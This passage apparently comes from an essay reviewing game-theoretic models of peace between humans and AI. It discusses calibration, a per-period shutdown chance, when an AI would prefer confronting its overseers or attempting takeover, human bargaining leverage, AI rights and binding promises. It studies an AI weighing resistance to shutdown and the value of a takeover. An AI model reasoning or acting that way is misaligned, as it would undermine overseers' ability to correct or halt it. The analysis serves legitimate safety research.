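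Developers may be able to get some of the benefit with less of the danger by aiming to improve an AI's calibration and testing carefully for discrimination. Good calibration helps an AI recognize when none of its plans is likely enough to work, while discrimination helps it find one that is. In experiments so far, calibration has generally improved more than discrimination, but developers may not be able to keep improving calibration without also improving discrimination.

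The case for AI systems having accurate beliefs is stronger while they have few real chances of winning a conflict. It weakens as their capabilities grow, unless overseers can make offers that an AI with accurate beliefs would believe.

### If nobody makes a mistake

Accurate beliefs would still not guarantee peace. Saklakov assumes that humans and an AI are rational and know each other's incentives. He argues that peace is then stable only if confronting humans would leave the AI worse off. Otherwise, humans would foresee the danger and try to shut the AI down first.

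The AI in the earlier example, which faces a 1% chance of shutdown each period, would prefer to cooperate only if it expected to lose more than about 49 periods of reward by confronting its overseers. Overseers could instead make shutdown less likely. If confrontation lost it no reward, the AI in this model would prefer to cooperate once the chance of shutdown fell below about one in 10,000 per period. But the overseers would then have given up most of their power to correct it, and the AI would still have to trust them not to change their minds.

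Saklakov suggests a 5% margin for errors in measuring an AI's incentives, though he calls the figure somewhat arbitrary. This margin would do little to offset overconfidence. In the example, cooperation is worth about 50 periods of reward, so the margin is 2.5 periods. If a takeover could fail and the AI overestimated its chance of success by only 0.03, it would overestimate the value of an attempt by 0.03 × 99, or about 3 periods, which is more than the margin.

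Checking an AI's incentives could also be impractical. Saklakov cites proofs that the computing needed to find the best plan with incomplete information grows exponentially in the worst case. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, these proofs rule out a quick general method, though they don't show that any particular AI would be hard to check.

Mohseni asks whether a peaceful agreement would leave humans as well off as they were before AI. If the AI does not care about humans, the answer depends on two sources of human leverage: how much output the AI would lose without human help, and how much damage humans could do if bargaining failed. Humans would be as well off as before only if these two losses together, as a fraction of what the AI could produce, exceed the share of resources needed to maintain their old standard of living.

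In Mohseni's example, AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so humans need a quarter of all resources to live as well as before. If the AI would lose 40% of its output without humans and they could destroy another 5%, their leverage is 0.45 and a deal that preserves their standard of living may be possible. If the AI would lose only 10% without them, their leverage falls to 0.15 and it would accept no such deal.

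Mohseni makes the same point in reply to the proposal for AI rights. The right to trade prevents conflict only while the AI gains more from trading than from taking what it wants, and the gains from trade shrink as the AI needs humans less. Salib and Goldstein expect those gains to last longer than many people think. Even an AI better at everything might leave some work to humans so that it could spend its time on something more valuable. Mohseni accepts that such work could have value but doubts that this is enough. The value must exceed what humans need, and if many people can offer the same work, competition will drive down the price.

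The disagreement is partly about how long human work will stay valuable, which can't be determined from either model. Salib and Goldstein agree that an AI that didn't need humans and had nothing to fear from them would have no reason to trade. Before AI reaches that point, both sides might gain from an agreement about the future, but humans who expect worse terms later have a reason to halt AI development while they can. A binding promise from the AI would remove that reason. Mohseni argues that humans should build the means to enforce such a promise while they can still halt development, because an AI that no longer needed them could dictate its terms.
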